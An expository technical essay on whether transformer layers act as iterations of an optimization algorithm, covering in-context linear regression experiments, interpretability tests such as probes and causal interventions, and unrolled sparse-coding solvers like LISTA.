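# Transformer Layers as Iterations of an Optimization Algorithm

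## Transformer layers, optimization steps and what might be optimized

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction to each vector and adds it to that vector. Many optimization algorithms also work by adding corrections to a current guess, so researchers have asked whether the layers of a trained transformer carry out the steps of an optimization algorithm and, if they do, what they optimize.

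The running vector for a token, to which every layer adds its output, has the name residual stream. With $x_l$ for its value on entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ for the function that the layer computes,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).$$

Gradient descent, the simplest of the optimizers in question, looks for numbers $w$ that make a loss $L(w)$ small. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the method moves a little way in the opposite direction, over and over:

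$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta \nabla L(w_k).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. The two lines match if the residual stream corresponds to $w$, the layer number to the step number, and $f_l$ to $-\eta \nabla L$. They also unroll in the same way. *Loopback Transformer* (Ouyang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the final state of a residual network as its first state plus the sum of all the updates. Similarly, the final guess of gradient descent is its starting point minus the sum of all the scaled gradients.

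Any function $g(x)$ can be written in this form, as $x + (g(x) - x)$, so adding a correction hardly limits what a layer can compute. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for setting transformer weights by hand, includes one for cancelling the residual, in which the layer's correction removes the old vector exactly and leaves a new one in its place. The optimization claim therefore has to be about which correction the layers add.

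Transformer layers also differ from gradient descent steps in three ways. Gradient descent applies the same rule at every step, whereas each transformer layer normally has its own weights. Gradient descent can run until the gradient is close to zero, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers (six in each half of the original design) and uses all of them on every input, easy or hard. Finally, gradient descent starts from a specified loss. The forward pass has no specified objective, so anyone who says it optimizes something has to supply one. Developers do specify a loss for training, usually the error in predicting the next token, but training adjusts the network's stored weights and ends before anyone uses the model. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reserves "optimization" for the forward pass through the layers and "learning" for the backward pass that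 sets their weights.

Some recent models, called looped transformers, reduce the mismatch over weights by applying the same layers several times. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists GLM-5.4, a model of about 750 billion parameters from November 2026 that runs its middle 28 layers twice, and the smaller Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle 12 layers three times. Two or three repeats are still few for an optimizer. Other designs, such as the one DeepSeek-AI (2025) proposed in *mHC*, keep several residual streams per token and mix them between layers. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such models. Extra streams can still fit the optimization view, since optimizers with momentum also carry more than one vector from step to step, but they leave it unclear which vector is the current guess.

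### Inside a layer

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and each part makes its own addition to the residual stream. (Whether "one step" means one part or the whole layer therefore varies from author to author.)

Attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys have a large product with its query:

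$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The softmax is the exponential followed by the division that makes the weights sum to one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, first divides the query-key dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, because dot products of long vectors grow large and push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. Its model runs eight attention heads in parallel and combines the results. In models that generate text, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

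Linear attention leaves out the softmax:

$$o_i = \sum_j v_j (k_j^\top q_i) = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^\top\Big) q_i.$$

The regrouping on the right is why so much of the theory uses this simplified form. The bracket is a matrix that the layer builds from the context and then applies to the query, much as a linear model applies its weights to an input. A layer can also build this matrix one token at a time, so it might optimize along the sequence in a separate sense. The regrouping fails with the softmax because each attention weight depends on all the keys.

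The feed-forward network acts on each token separately. In the original design it is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_2 \max(0,\, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

with matrices $W_1, W_2$ and vectors $b_1, b_2$ that differ from layer to layer.

Layer normalization keeps the vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean $\mu(x)$ of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and applies a learned gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ entry by entry:

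$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)\mathbf{1}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta.$$

The position of layer normalization affects the comparison with gradient descent. The original transformer normalized after each addition, $x \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$, where $F is either of the layer's two parts. According to *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026), large models have mostly switched to normalizing the input to $F$ instead, $x \leftarrow x + F(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. This leaves the residual stream as a plain running sum, which exactly matches the update at the start of this section. The original version rescales the sum after every addition, so it most closely resembles a projected method, which takes a step and then moves the result back into an allowed set.

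### Least squares and faster ways to solve it

Most of the exact results concern one problem, least squares. Given inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and targets $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it asks for the weights $w$ with the smallest mean squared error:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2.$$

Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows, $y$ the list of targets, and $S = X^\top X$. When $S$ has an inverse, the least-squares solution is $w = S^{-1}X^\top y$. When there are too few examples to determine $w$ uniquely, the usual choice is the shortest $w$ among those that fit best.

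Up to the factor $1/n$, $S$ describes the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends in each direction. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is the condition number, $\kappa$, and gradient descent is slow when $\kappa$ is large. Suppose a loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Each gradient step multiplies the remaining error in a direction by one minus $\eta$ times the curvature, so $\eta$ must stay below 0.02 or the error in the steep direction will grow. At $\eta = 0.01$, one step removes the error in the steep direction, but the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall a hundredfold.

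Preconditioning is the standard remedy. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ before each step:

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta P \nabla L(w_k).$$

If $P$ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, one step with $\eta = 1$ lands on the solution. But finding that inverse is as hard as the original problem. Iterative Newton works towards it by improving an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of $S$:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k X^\top y.$$

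The estimate starts at $M_0 = \alpha S$ for a small enough positive number $\alpha$. The method is fast because each step squares the remaining error: $I - M_{k+1}S = (I - M_k S)^2$. In the example above, with $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, the error in the flat direction starts at 0.9999 and barely shrinks at first. After 16 steps it is below a hundredth. The 17th step reduces it to about two millionths, which would take gradient descent about 1,300 steps.

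In general, to reach an error of $\epsilon$ on a problem with condition number $\kappa$, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like $\kappa \log(1/\epsilon)$, while the number for Iterative Newton grows like $\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon)$. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out these rates in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* because the gap between them is wide enough to detect. A network of a dozen layers that solves badly conditioned problems to high accuracy cannot be taking one plain gradient step per layer. Iterative Newton is a serious rival explanation partly because it only requires multiplying and adding matrices.

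### The regression prompt

In-context learning means adapting to examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. For example, a language model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by a new English word, will often translate the new word. The correct procedure for such a task is hard to specify, so researchers who want to identify the algorithm a model uses usually study tasks where a formula gives the best answer.

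*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* supplied the standard one in 2022. For each prompt, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) draws a random weight vector $w$ with 20 entries and some random inputs, computes $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and presents the sequence

$$(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}}).$$

The transformer must output the missing $y$ for the query. Each prompt has a new $w$, so memorizing old answers doesn't help and the network must use the examples in the prompt. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) describes training on a stream of such prompts as learning a learning algorithm from data. This setup involves two losses. The training loss is the query error averaged over many prompts, and training lowers it by changing the transformer's weights. The in-context loss is a predictor's error on the examples inside one prompt,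 and any process that lowers it leaves the transformer's weights unchanged.

Least squares is the optimal method for these prompts, so no network can achieve a lower error. The 2022 experiments also compared the transformer with a cruder method, which averages the products $y_i x_i$ to estimate $w$. This estimate equals the result of one gradient descent step from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 1. Performance on the task can therefore be placed on a scale, with one gradient step near the bottom and the exact solution at the top.

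Differences in experimental set-up affect how the results can be interpreted. In the main experiments of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) put each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ into a single token, so the network did not have to match inputs to targets. Fu and colleagues kept them in separate tokens. A transformer ordinarily produces a prediction only at the end, so to treat layers as iterations, Fu and colleagues also had to train a separate readout for every layer, which maps the residual stream linearly to a prediction.

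### What the layers might be optimizing

The claim that layers perform optimization steps leaves open what is updated, what quantity decreases, and what counts as a step. Researchers have specified these details in three ways, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

On the implicit-weights reading, the variable is the weight matrix $W$ of a small linear predictor. The objective is the in-context loss, and a step is a gradient update $\Delta W$. The transformer stores no such matrix, which looks like a fatal objection until one sees where the update can go instead. von Oswald and colleagues start from the identity

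$$L(W + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N \|W x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\|^2.$$

Changing the weights has the same effect on the loss as keeping them and shifting the targets. A layer that subtracts $\Delta W x_i$ from the target part of every token therefore performs the gradient step without storing $W$. The same subtraction at the query token produces the prediction, up to a sign. A single linear attention layer with suitable weights can do this. A trained network that worked this way would be an example of mesa-optimization, in which a model runs an optimization process with its own objective. This interpretation makes precise predictions for regression prompts, but ordinary text does not arrive as input-target pairs, so its proponents must first define the in-context loss there.

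In the energy reading, the variable being optimized is the whole collection of token vectors. The objective is an energy function, which computes a single number from those vectors, and each step is whatever a layer adds to them. This reading requires neither examples in the prompt nor a hidden predictor. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) give its general form in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, where the input is the starting point, each layer is one iteration, and the output is the minimizer of some latent objective. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) splits the energy into two parts and treats attention as an approximate downhill step on one and the feed-forward network as a step on the other. Zimin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2026) use a similar split in *YuriiFormer*, where one part depends on how tokens interact and the other on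 each token alone.

Learned weights make it harder to interpret transformer layers as optimization steps. Zimin and colleagues treat some of the matrices in a layer as preconditioners, but the value matrix in attention can draw tokens together in one layer and drive them apart in the next. They therefore do not regard transformers as consistently minimizing or maximizing a fixed energy. This weakens the interpretation, because if the preconditioner and even the sign of the step may change from layer to layer, it is hard to name an update that would not count as an optimization step.

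The prediction-error reading is older and comes from image recognition. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, studied residual networks, which have the same additive update as transformers but no attention. The variable is the hidden state $h_i$, the objective is the loss of the network's final prediction, and the step is the output $F_i(h_i)$ of a block of layers. For small corrections,

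$$L(h_i + F_i(h_i)) \approx L(h_i) + F_i(h_i) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i}.$$

Training lowers the final loss, so it favours blocks whose output points against the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the cosine between output and gradient was negative in every block, as expected, and most strongly so in the later ones. The approximation is poor for some early blocks because, in two of the four architectures, the first few blocks changed the hidden state by up to twice its length.

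The loss depends on the correct label, which the network does not have when it classifies a new picture, so no block can compute the gradient of the loss. The blocks have learned to move in directions that usually lower the loss, which is a weaker property than running gradient descent. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) adds constraints to training that force the loss to fall from layer to layer, and it similarly distinguishes networks that descend in this sense from networks built to solve an optimization problem.

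On a noiseless regression prompt with enough examples, the implicit-weights and prediction-error interpretations are hard to tell apart, because weights that bring the in-context loss to zero also answer the query correctly. They differ when the targets are noisy, because a predictor that fully minimizes the in-context loss fits the noise, which can increase its error on the query. Layers can also optimize an energy that is unrelated to prediction. Zimin and colleagues discuss a simplified model of attention in which the query, key and value matrices all equal the identity. In this model, the tokens move in a way that steadily increases an interaction energy, and they gather into clusters. This is a form of optimization, but it has nothing to do with any task because the model has no learned weights.

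## Which tests can show that a network runs an optimization algorithm

Layers could optimize any of the things described above, but whether a particular network does so is an empirical question. The phrase "transformers learn by gradient descent" can mean anything from a remark about what the architecture permits to a detailed claim about what one trained model computes.

### From possible weights to causal evidence

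The weakest claim is that some choice of weights would make a transformer run the algorithm, which can be proved by writing down the weights and checking the algebra. Such a proof shows that a transformer is large and complex enough to run the algorithm, but not that a trained transformer uses it, because the same architecture can run several algorithms. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives weights for a gradient descent step and for a step of exact ridge regression (least squares with an added penalty on large weights). Fu and colleagues gave weights that run Iterative Newton. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) gives a construction that uses linear attention to compute the least-squares solution from its formula.

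A stronger claim is that training finds such weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that other researchers moved from the first claim to this one without justification. In a very small model, the claim can be tested by comparing the trained weights with the hand-built ones. von Oswald and colleagues did this for a single linear attention layer. Only certain products of its matrices affect the output, and one product can grow while another shrinks to compensate, so they first corrected for this rescaling. They then averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones and found that the loss stayed the same. Such a match is close to conclusive, since a network with the constructed weights does whatever the construction does. With five layers, however, the averaged weights did worse even after the same correction.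 For larger networks, the evidence has to come from behaviour and activations.

Matching outputs are the easiest behavioural evidence to collect, but they are weak evidence of which algorithm a network runs. Training pushes any capable network towards the best available predictor, which is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ on regression prompts with Gaussian weights of variance $\tau^2$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A well-trained transformer should therefore agree with ridge regression whether it uses gradient descent, Newton steps or an unknown algorithm. A mismatch is more informative because it rules out the candidate algorithm. Akyürek and colleagues treat output comparisons as evidence of which function the network computes, and examine the network's internals for evidence of how it does so.

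One test, used by Fu and colleagues, compares each layer's prediction with the successive estimates of a candidate algorithm and finds the step it most resembles. Some step will always be the closest, so a single match is weak evidence, and the pattern across layers matters more. If each layer performs a fixed number of steps, the best-matching step should increase linearly with depth. This pattern can distinguish gradient descent from Iterative Newton. After $k$ steps, the gradient descent estimate contains powers of $S = X^\top X$ only up to about $k$, whereas the matrix in Iterative Newton contains powers up to $2^{k+1}-1$. A network that converges as fast as Iterative Newton will therefore appear to take exponentially more gradient descent steps as depth increases.

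Another test uses a probe, a small model trained to recover a chosen quantity from the network's activations. Akyürek and colleagues probed for $X^\top y$ and for the least-squares weights, both of which a regression algorithm might compute before making a prediction. Recovering a quantity this way shows that the network represents it, but not that the network uses it.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give an unusually clear case of a probe recovering a value that the answer positions do not read from the probed token. They trained ten-layer transformers to report one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit at position $D$ is $\lfloor N/B^D \rfloor \bmod B$, and the obvious way to find it is to compute the power, then the quotient, then the remainder. Linear probes at the token for $D$ recovered the power almost perfectly and the quotient nearly as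 well ($R^2 = 0.96$). Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in another prompt. Using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, although it should have if the quotient travelled along this route. Using a prompt with a different $D$ switched the answer to the other prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases, so this route carried information about $D$ alone. The quotient might matter elsewhere in the network, although in a wider search they found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly travelled separately and were combined late.

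The strongest claim is that changing an intermediate state changes the output as it would in the algorithm. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) tests its hypotheses this way, by copying an attention head's activations from one sequence into another and measuring how much the target token's probability changes. *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* (2024) uses in-context linear regression to develop four criteria, some correlational and some causal, for deciding whether a transformer uses a given method.

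A network can also pass a causal test without running the algorithm. To edit a variable, the experimenter needs a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. In the paper's experiments, complicated maps scored 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score.

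Simple maps reduce the problem but do not remove it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the same network. One response they discuss is to stop requiring a unique explanation and ask only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or help people control it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that the field still lacks a precise definition of a valid interpretation. They propose testing whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is. One could try this test on a trained regression model and a hand-built one.

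Regression has an advantage here because the hand-built weights specify in advance where the estimate is stored. A test based on them therefore needs little or no fitting of the map.

### Any path goes downhill on something

Finding a function that decreases at every layer does not show that a network runs an optimization algorithm. Suppose the residual stream passes through the points $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_L$ and never returns to an earlier one. Define $V(x_l) = L - l$ and interpolate smoothly between these points. $V$ then falls by one at every layer, even if the network translates French or plays chess.

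Any step $\Delta$ that points even slightly downhill on a function $V$ can be written as a preconditioned gradient step, $\Delta = -P\nabla V$, for some positive-definite matrix $P$. A similar fact holds in continuous time, according to *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*. If $V$ never increases along the solutions of a differential equation, then under mild conditions the right-hand side of the equation can be written as a matrix times the gradient of $V$. The claim that a network's layers descend some energy therefore rules out very little by itself. About the only thing it excludes is a looped transformer that returns to an earlier state, because a fixed function that decreases at every step cannot return to an earlier value.

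To test whether a network runs an optimization algorithm, researchers can fix the objective before looking at the activations and then predict new cases. The in-context squared error meets the first requirement because it comes from the task, not from reverse-engineering a trained network. For one linear attention layer, this leaves only the learning rate to fit, and von Oswald and colleagues compared the resulting predictions with the layer's on 10,000 fresh problems. An objective $V$ invented to fit an observed path makes no such predictions, because it is defined only by that path.

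Researchers can still make the candidate algorithm more flexible until it fits, however. When plain gradient descent did not fit their deeper models, von Oswald and colleagues turned to GD++, a variant that also transforms the input data at each step. To fit a five-layer model, they tuned two numbers per layer, ten in all. That is still few compared with the number of predictions to be explained. But a variant adopted after the original failed should be tested on new data that played no part in choosing it, and so should an energy function.

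### Whether a fixed-purpose solver is an optimizer

The triviality objection also underlies a disagreement about terminology, recorded in the forum post *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. One commenter, davidad, called the work of von Oswald and colleagues strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice. Another, nostalgebraist, answered that the label is vacuous for a system that cannot adapt to a change of objective, because for any program one can pick a function that the program's behavior maximizes. nostalgebraist was willing to say that the network implements gradient-descent-on-squared-error as one indivisible routine, but not that it contains a general gradient descent procedure that happens to be working on squared error.

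The gradient of the squared error multiplies each input $x_i$ by the residual $w^\top x_i - y_i$, while the gradient of the absolute error multiplies $x_i$ by the sign of the residual. A linear attention layer can compute the residual but not its sign, so no prompt could make it follow the gradient of the absolute error instead.

There are reasons both for and against calling the trained layer an optimizer. The definition that introduced the term "mesa-optimization" requires a search guided by an objective that the system represents explicitly. The trained layer has the form of one particular gradient built into its weights, and it is doubtful that this counts as representing the objective. But people call a least-squares routine in a software library an optimizer even though it can only solve least-squares problems. Intermediate cases are hard to classify, such as a network that switches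 between three losses depending on the prompt, or one whose loss someone could switch by changing a single internal parameter.

It seems best to separate two empirical questions: which loss the network takes steps on, and whether anything can make it take steps on a different one. The regression experiments provide evidence almost entirely about the first. They also provide little evidence about the mesa-optimizers that people usually worry about, which would choose actions for their effects on the world.

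### Data on which the rivals agree

Suppose that $X^\top X = cI$, so that the loss curves equally in every direction, and write $b = X^\top y$. The closed-form solution is $w = b/c$. A gradient step from zero gives $w = \eta b/n$, which equals $b/c$ when $\eta = n/c$. A full Newton step, with the inverse of the curvature matrix $cI/n$ as preconditioner, gives

$$w = \frac{n}{c} \cdot \frac{b}{n} = \frac{b}{c}.$$

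All three methods make the same prediction, $b^\top x_{\text{query}}/c$, for every query. Every estimate from iterative Newton also points along $b$, because its matrix $M_k$ stays a multiple of the identity. The ridge solution, $b/(c+\lambda)$, points along $b$ too. The cosine between any two of these methods' weight vectors is therefore 1, so cosine similarity can't be used to distinguish them.

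These methods can give different answers when the curvature is uneven. Let $X^\top X$ be diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and let the true weights be $(1, 1)$, so that $b = (100, 1)$. For the query $(0, 1)$, the closed form and the full Newton step both return the correct answer, 1. A gradient step scaled to fit the steep direction exactly gives the weights $(1, 0.01)$ and the answer 0.01. The first update of Iterative Newton, starting from $\alpha = 1/10{,}000$, gives about 0.0002.

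When inputs are drawn at random with equal variance in every direction, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X$ are nearly equal only if the prompt has many more examples than dimensions. The longest prompts that Fu and colleagues used in training had 40 examples in 20 dimensions, which typically gives $X^\top X$ a condition number of around 25. Tests on isotropic data can therefore still distinguish between algorithms, though less sharply than tests on data designed for the purpose.

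### Tests that separate them

A good test with ill-conditioned data has to vary the steep directions between prompts. Otherwise, training could store a suitable preconditioner in the weights, and a single step would be enough. Fu and colleagues therefore drew new directions for each prompt, giving half of them a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1. Plain gradient descent needs about 2,000 steps on these problems, so a transformer that solves them in 12 layers cannot be running it. A fixed preconditioner would not make gradient descent fast enough, because the steep directions change with each prompt. Several other methods remain possible, including BFGS, which builds up an estimate of the curvature, and variants of gradient descent that adapt to the prompt. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that their transformers approximate some second-order method, meaning one that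 corrects for curvature.

Testing a network on shifted inputs can show whether it has learned a general rule or one that works only on the training distribution. Gradient descent with a stored learning rate can also fail on shifted inputs. Suppose one step at that rate removes an error completely at the training scale. Doubling the inputs quadruples the curvature, so a step at the same rate turns an error of 1 into an error of −3. A network that runs this algorithm should fail in the same way. Matching failures are better evidence than matching successes because training did not push the network towards them.

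Scaling up the targets is a less specific test. Gradient descent from zero, Iterative Newton and the closed form are all linear in the targets, so if the targets grow tenfold, the squared errors should grow a hundredfold. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase of $10^8$ in a 12-layer transformer, which is evidence against exact versions of all three algorithms.

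Applying a trained layer repeatedly shows whether it has learned a reusable step or a transformation that works only in its original position. Von Oswald and colleagues had to multiply the steps of both their layer and gradient descent by 0.75 before comparing them over many repetitions, because a learning rate tuned for a single step is too large for many. Failure is weaker evidence against an optimization algorithm in a deep network with separate weights per layer, because each layer may have a learning rate suited to its position or perform a different computation.

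Editing an intermediate estimate is the most specific of these tests. Suppose someone replaces the estimate with $w'$ when $r$ steps remain. If $w^*$ is the least-squares solution, gradient descent must finish at

$$w^* + \Big(I - \frac{\eta}{n} X^\top X\Big)^r (w' - w^*).$$

If each step halves the error, for example, three more layers should leave an eighth of it. Iterative Newton carries forward the matrix $M_k$ and computes the weights from it only at the end, so overwriting $M_k$ midway should have a lasting effect, but overwriting the weights should not. The edit has to match how the network stores its estimate. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues spreads the estimate over the target entries of all the example tokens. Changing only the query token would shift the answer by a constant amount that later layers would not repair, and someone who saw this might wrongly conclude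 that the network does not iterate.

Comparisons with untrained networks guard against probes, readouts and maps that compute the intermediate quantities themselves. In the digit task, Darade and Thorat could recover these quantities from networks with random weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Only the improvement over that baseline is evidence of what training produced. Akyürek and colleagues instead used a control transformer trained on prompts that all shared one weight vector, so it did not need to learn from the examples. Probes recovered much less from this control.

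Liu and colleagues test for numerical precision, a demanding standard borrowed from numerical analysis. In 32-bit arithmetic, gradient descent can reduce the mean squared error to about $10^{-14}$ if it runs long enough. A network that faithfully executes the algorithm should likewise keep improving as it gets deeper. A plateau at a much larger error is evidence against faithful execution, though the network may still run the algorithm approximately. Liu and colleagues prove that a single softmax attention head cannot multiply two numbers exactly for all inputs. Fu and colleagues suspect that training gives little incentive for precision once the error is tiny.

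A final test is to shuffle the examples. Full-batch gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues point out that an algorithm equivalent to a network's in-context learning must respond to every reordering as the network does, and they use this to argue against gradient descent in language models. However, sensitivity to order rules out full-batch gradient descent but not online gradient descent, which updates on one example at a time. Suppose two examples have the input 1 and the targets 0 and 2. Full-batch gradient descent converges to a weight of 1 in either order. If each online step fits the new example exactly, online gradient descent ends at 0 or 2, depending on which target came last.

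## What trained solvers built from known algorithms teach

Nobody knows in advance which algorithm a trained transformer runs, if any. Since 2010, researchers in signal processing have instead started with a known algorithm, turned a fixed number of its iterations into the layers of a network, and then trained the parameters. This practice, called unrolling, lets them see how much of the algorithm remains after training. Unrolled networks are a favourable case for the optimization reading because their designers gave every layer the form of an optimization step. If even these layers can't be interpreted as optimization steps after training, there is more reason to doubt the optimization reading of a transformer's layers.

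### Turning ISTA into layers

The first unrolled algorithm solves sparse coding, which rebuilds an input vector $x$, such as a small patch of an image, from a few columns of a matrix $D$, the dictionary. The code $z$ lists how much of each column to use. It should minimize

$$E(z) = \tfrac12\|x - Dz\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the second term pushes entries to zero.

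That second term has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent does not quite apply. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, ISTA, gets round the kink by minimizing a simpler function that lies on or above $E$. Let $c$ be the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$, which is the largest curvature of the squared error. Pretending that the curvature is $c$ in every direction gives an upper bound on $E$ that touches it at the current code $z_k$. Up to a constant, the bound is

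$$\tfrac{c}{2}\|z - v\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1, \qquad v = z_k - \tfrac1c D^\top(Dz_k - x).$$

Here $v$ is the result of an ordinary gradient step on the squared error. The rest splits into a separate problem for each entry. If the best $z_i$ is positive, setting the derivative to zero gives $z_i = v_i - \lambda/c$. If it is negative, $z_i = v_i + \lambda/c$, and if $v_i$ is within $\lambda/c$ of zero, the best $z_i$ is zero. This operation is soft thresholding, $h_\theta(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\max(|v|-\theta, 0)$, so one iteration of ISTA is a gradient step followed by a soft threshold:

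$$z_{k+1} = h_{\lambda/c}\big(z_k - \tfrac1c D^\top(Dz_k - x)\big).$$

Minimizing the upper bound cannot raise $E$, so ISTA never goes uphill.

Collecting the terms in $x$ and $z_k$ turns the iteration into something that looks like a network layer:

$$z_{k+1} = h_\theta(Wx + Uz_k), \qquad W = \tfrac1c D^\top, \quad U = I - \tfrac1c D^\top D.$$

Two matrix multiplications come before a nonlinearity, the difference of two functions of the kind in a transformer's feed-forward network: $h_\theta(v) = \max(0, v-\theta) - \max(0, -v-\theta)$. The matrix $U$ makes the entries of the code compete, so that when two similar columns could both account for an edge in the picture, one suppresses the other.

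*Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (Gregor and LeCun, 2010) stacked a fixed number of these layers and trained $W$, $U$ and $\theta$ instead of computing them from $D$. The result is called learned ISTA, or LISTA. All its layers shared the same parameters, whereas later versions usually give each layer its own. The training loss was the squared distance between the last layer's code and the optimal code, computed beforehand with a conventional solver.

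On image patches of 10 by 10 pixels and codes with 100 entries, LISTA had an error of 1.50 after one iteration. FISTA, a faster version of ISTA that uses momentum, had an error of 21 after one iteration and needed 18 iterations to match LISTA's 1.50. With 400 entries, it needed 35 to match one iteration of LISTA. LISTA's count leaves out an initial thresholding of $Wx$, so one iteration is two layers. Further iterations helped less, and seven brought LISTA's error down to 0.52. Gregor and LeCun put the speed-up at roughly twentyfold, but only for approximate answers. They also unrolled coordinate descent, which changes one entry of the code at a time. After many iterations, the original algorithm had a lower error than the trained version, at least if training had started from random matrices.

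ISTA has to work on any input, while LISTA only has to work on inputs like those in its training set. Moreau and Bruna (2016) similarly point out that generic solvers are optimal for their class but ignore the particular problem's structure and the distribution of inputs. Every patch shares one dictionary, so training can store facts about the dictionary's curvature in the weights. This weakens any argument from speed alone, because a network that beats an algorithm's textbook rate may still be taking steps of the textbook form, with parameters tuned to the problem. This explanation applies much less to the regression experiments of Fu and colleagues, because each prompt has its own steep directions.

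### What convergence forces on the weights

Once $W$ and $U$ are free, nothing in the architecture makes them fit together. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, proved that convergence does. In their setting $x = Dz^*$ for some code $z^*$ with few nonzero entries, and the network has to recover $z^*$ itself. Layer $k$ has its own $W_k$, $U_k$ and $\theta_k$. If the $U_k$ stay bounded and the outputs converge to $z^*$ uniformly over all such codes of bounded size, then

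$$U_k - (I - W_k D) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_k \to 0.$$

The reasoning is short. Late in the network the code is already close to $z^*$, so a layer has to map $z^*$ to itself. On the nonzero entries this requires

$$W_k D z^* + U_k z^* - \theta_k\,\mathrm{sign}(z^*) \approx z^*.$$

The same must hold for $2z^*$. Doubling the code doubles every term except the one with the threshold, so the threshold has to be close to zero. That leaves $(W_kD + U_k)z^* \approx z^*$ for every sparse code, which is only possible if $U_k \approx I - W_kD$. With this relation in place, known as weight coupling, the layer becomes

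$$z_{k+1} = h_{\theta_k}\big(z_k + W_k(x - Dz_k)\big).$$

The layer compares the input with the current reconstruction and corrects the code according to the difference. So any LISTA network that converges in this sense must recover much of what makes ISTA an iterative method, but it need not recover the gradient, because $W_k$ does not have to be a multiple of $D^\top$.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, for sufficiently sparse codes, some choice of parameters for the coupled network achieves

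$$\|z_k - z^*\| \le sB\,e^{-rk} + C\sigma,$$

where $s$ is the largest number of nonzero entries, $B$ bounds their size, $\sigma$ bounds the noise, and the positive constants $r$ and $C$ depend on $D$ and $s$. Without noise, this bound shrinks by a constant factor per layer, which numerical analysts call linear convergence. The general guarantees for ISTA and FISTA shrink only like $1/k$ and $1/k^2$. As Hoppe, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Learned ISTA*, point out, training may not find the parameters in the theorem. The gap between possible weights and learned weights is thus still there when the architecture is a copy of the algorithm.

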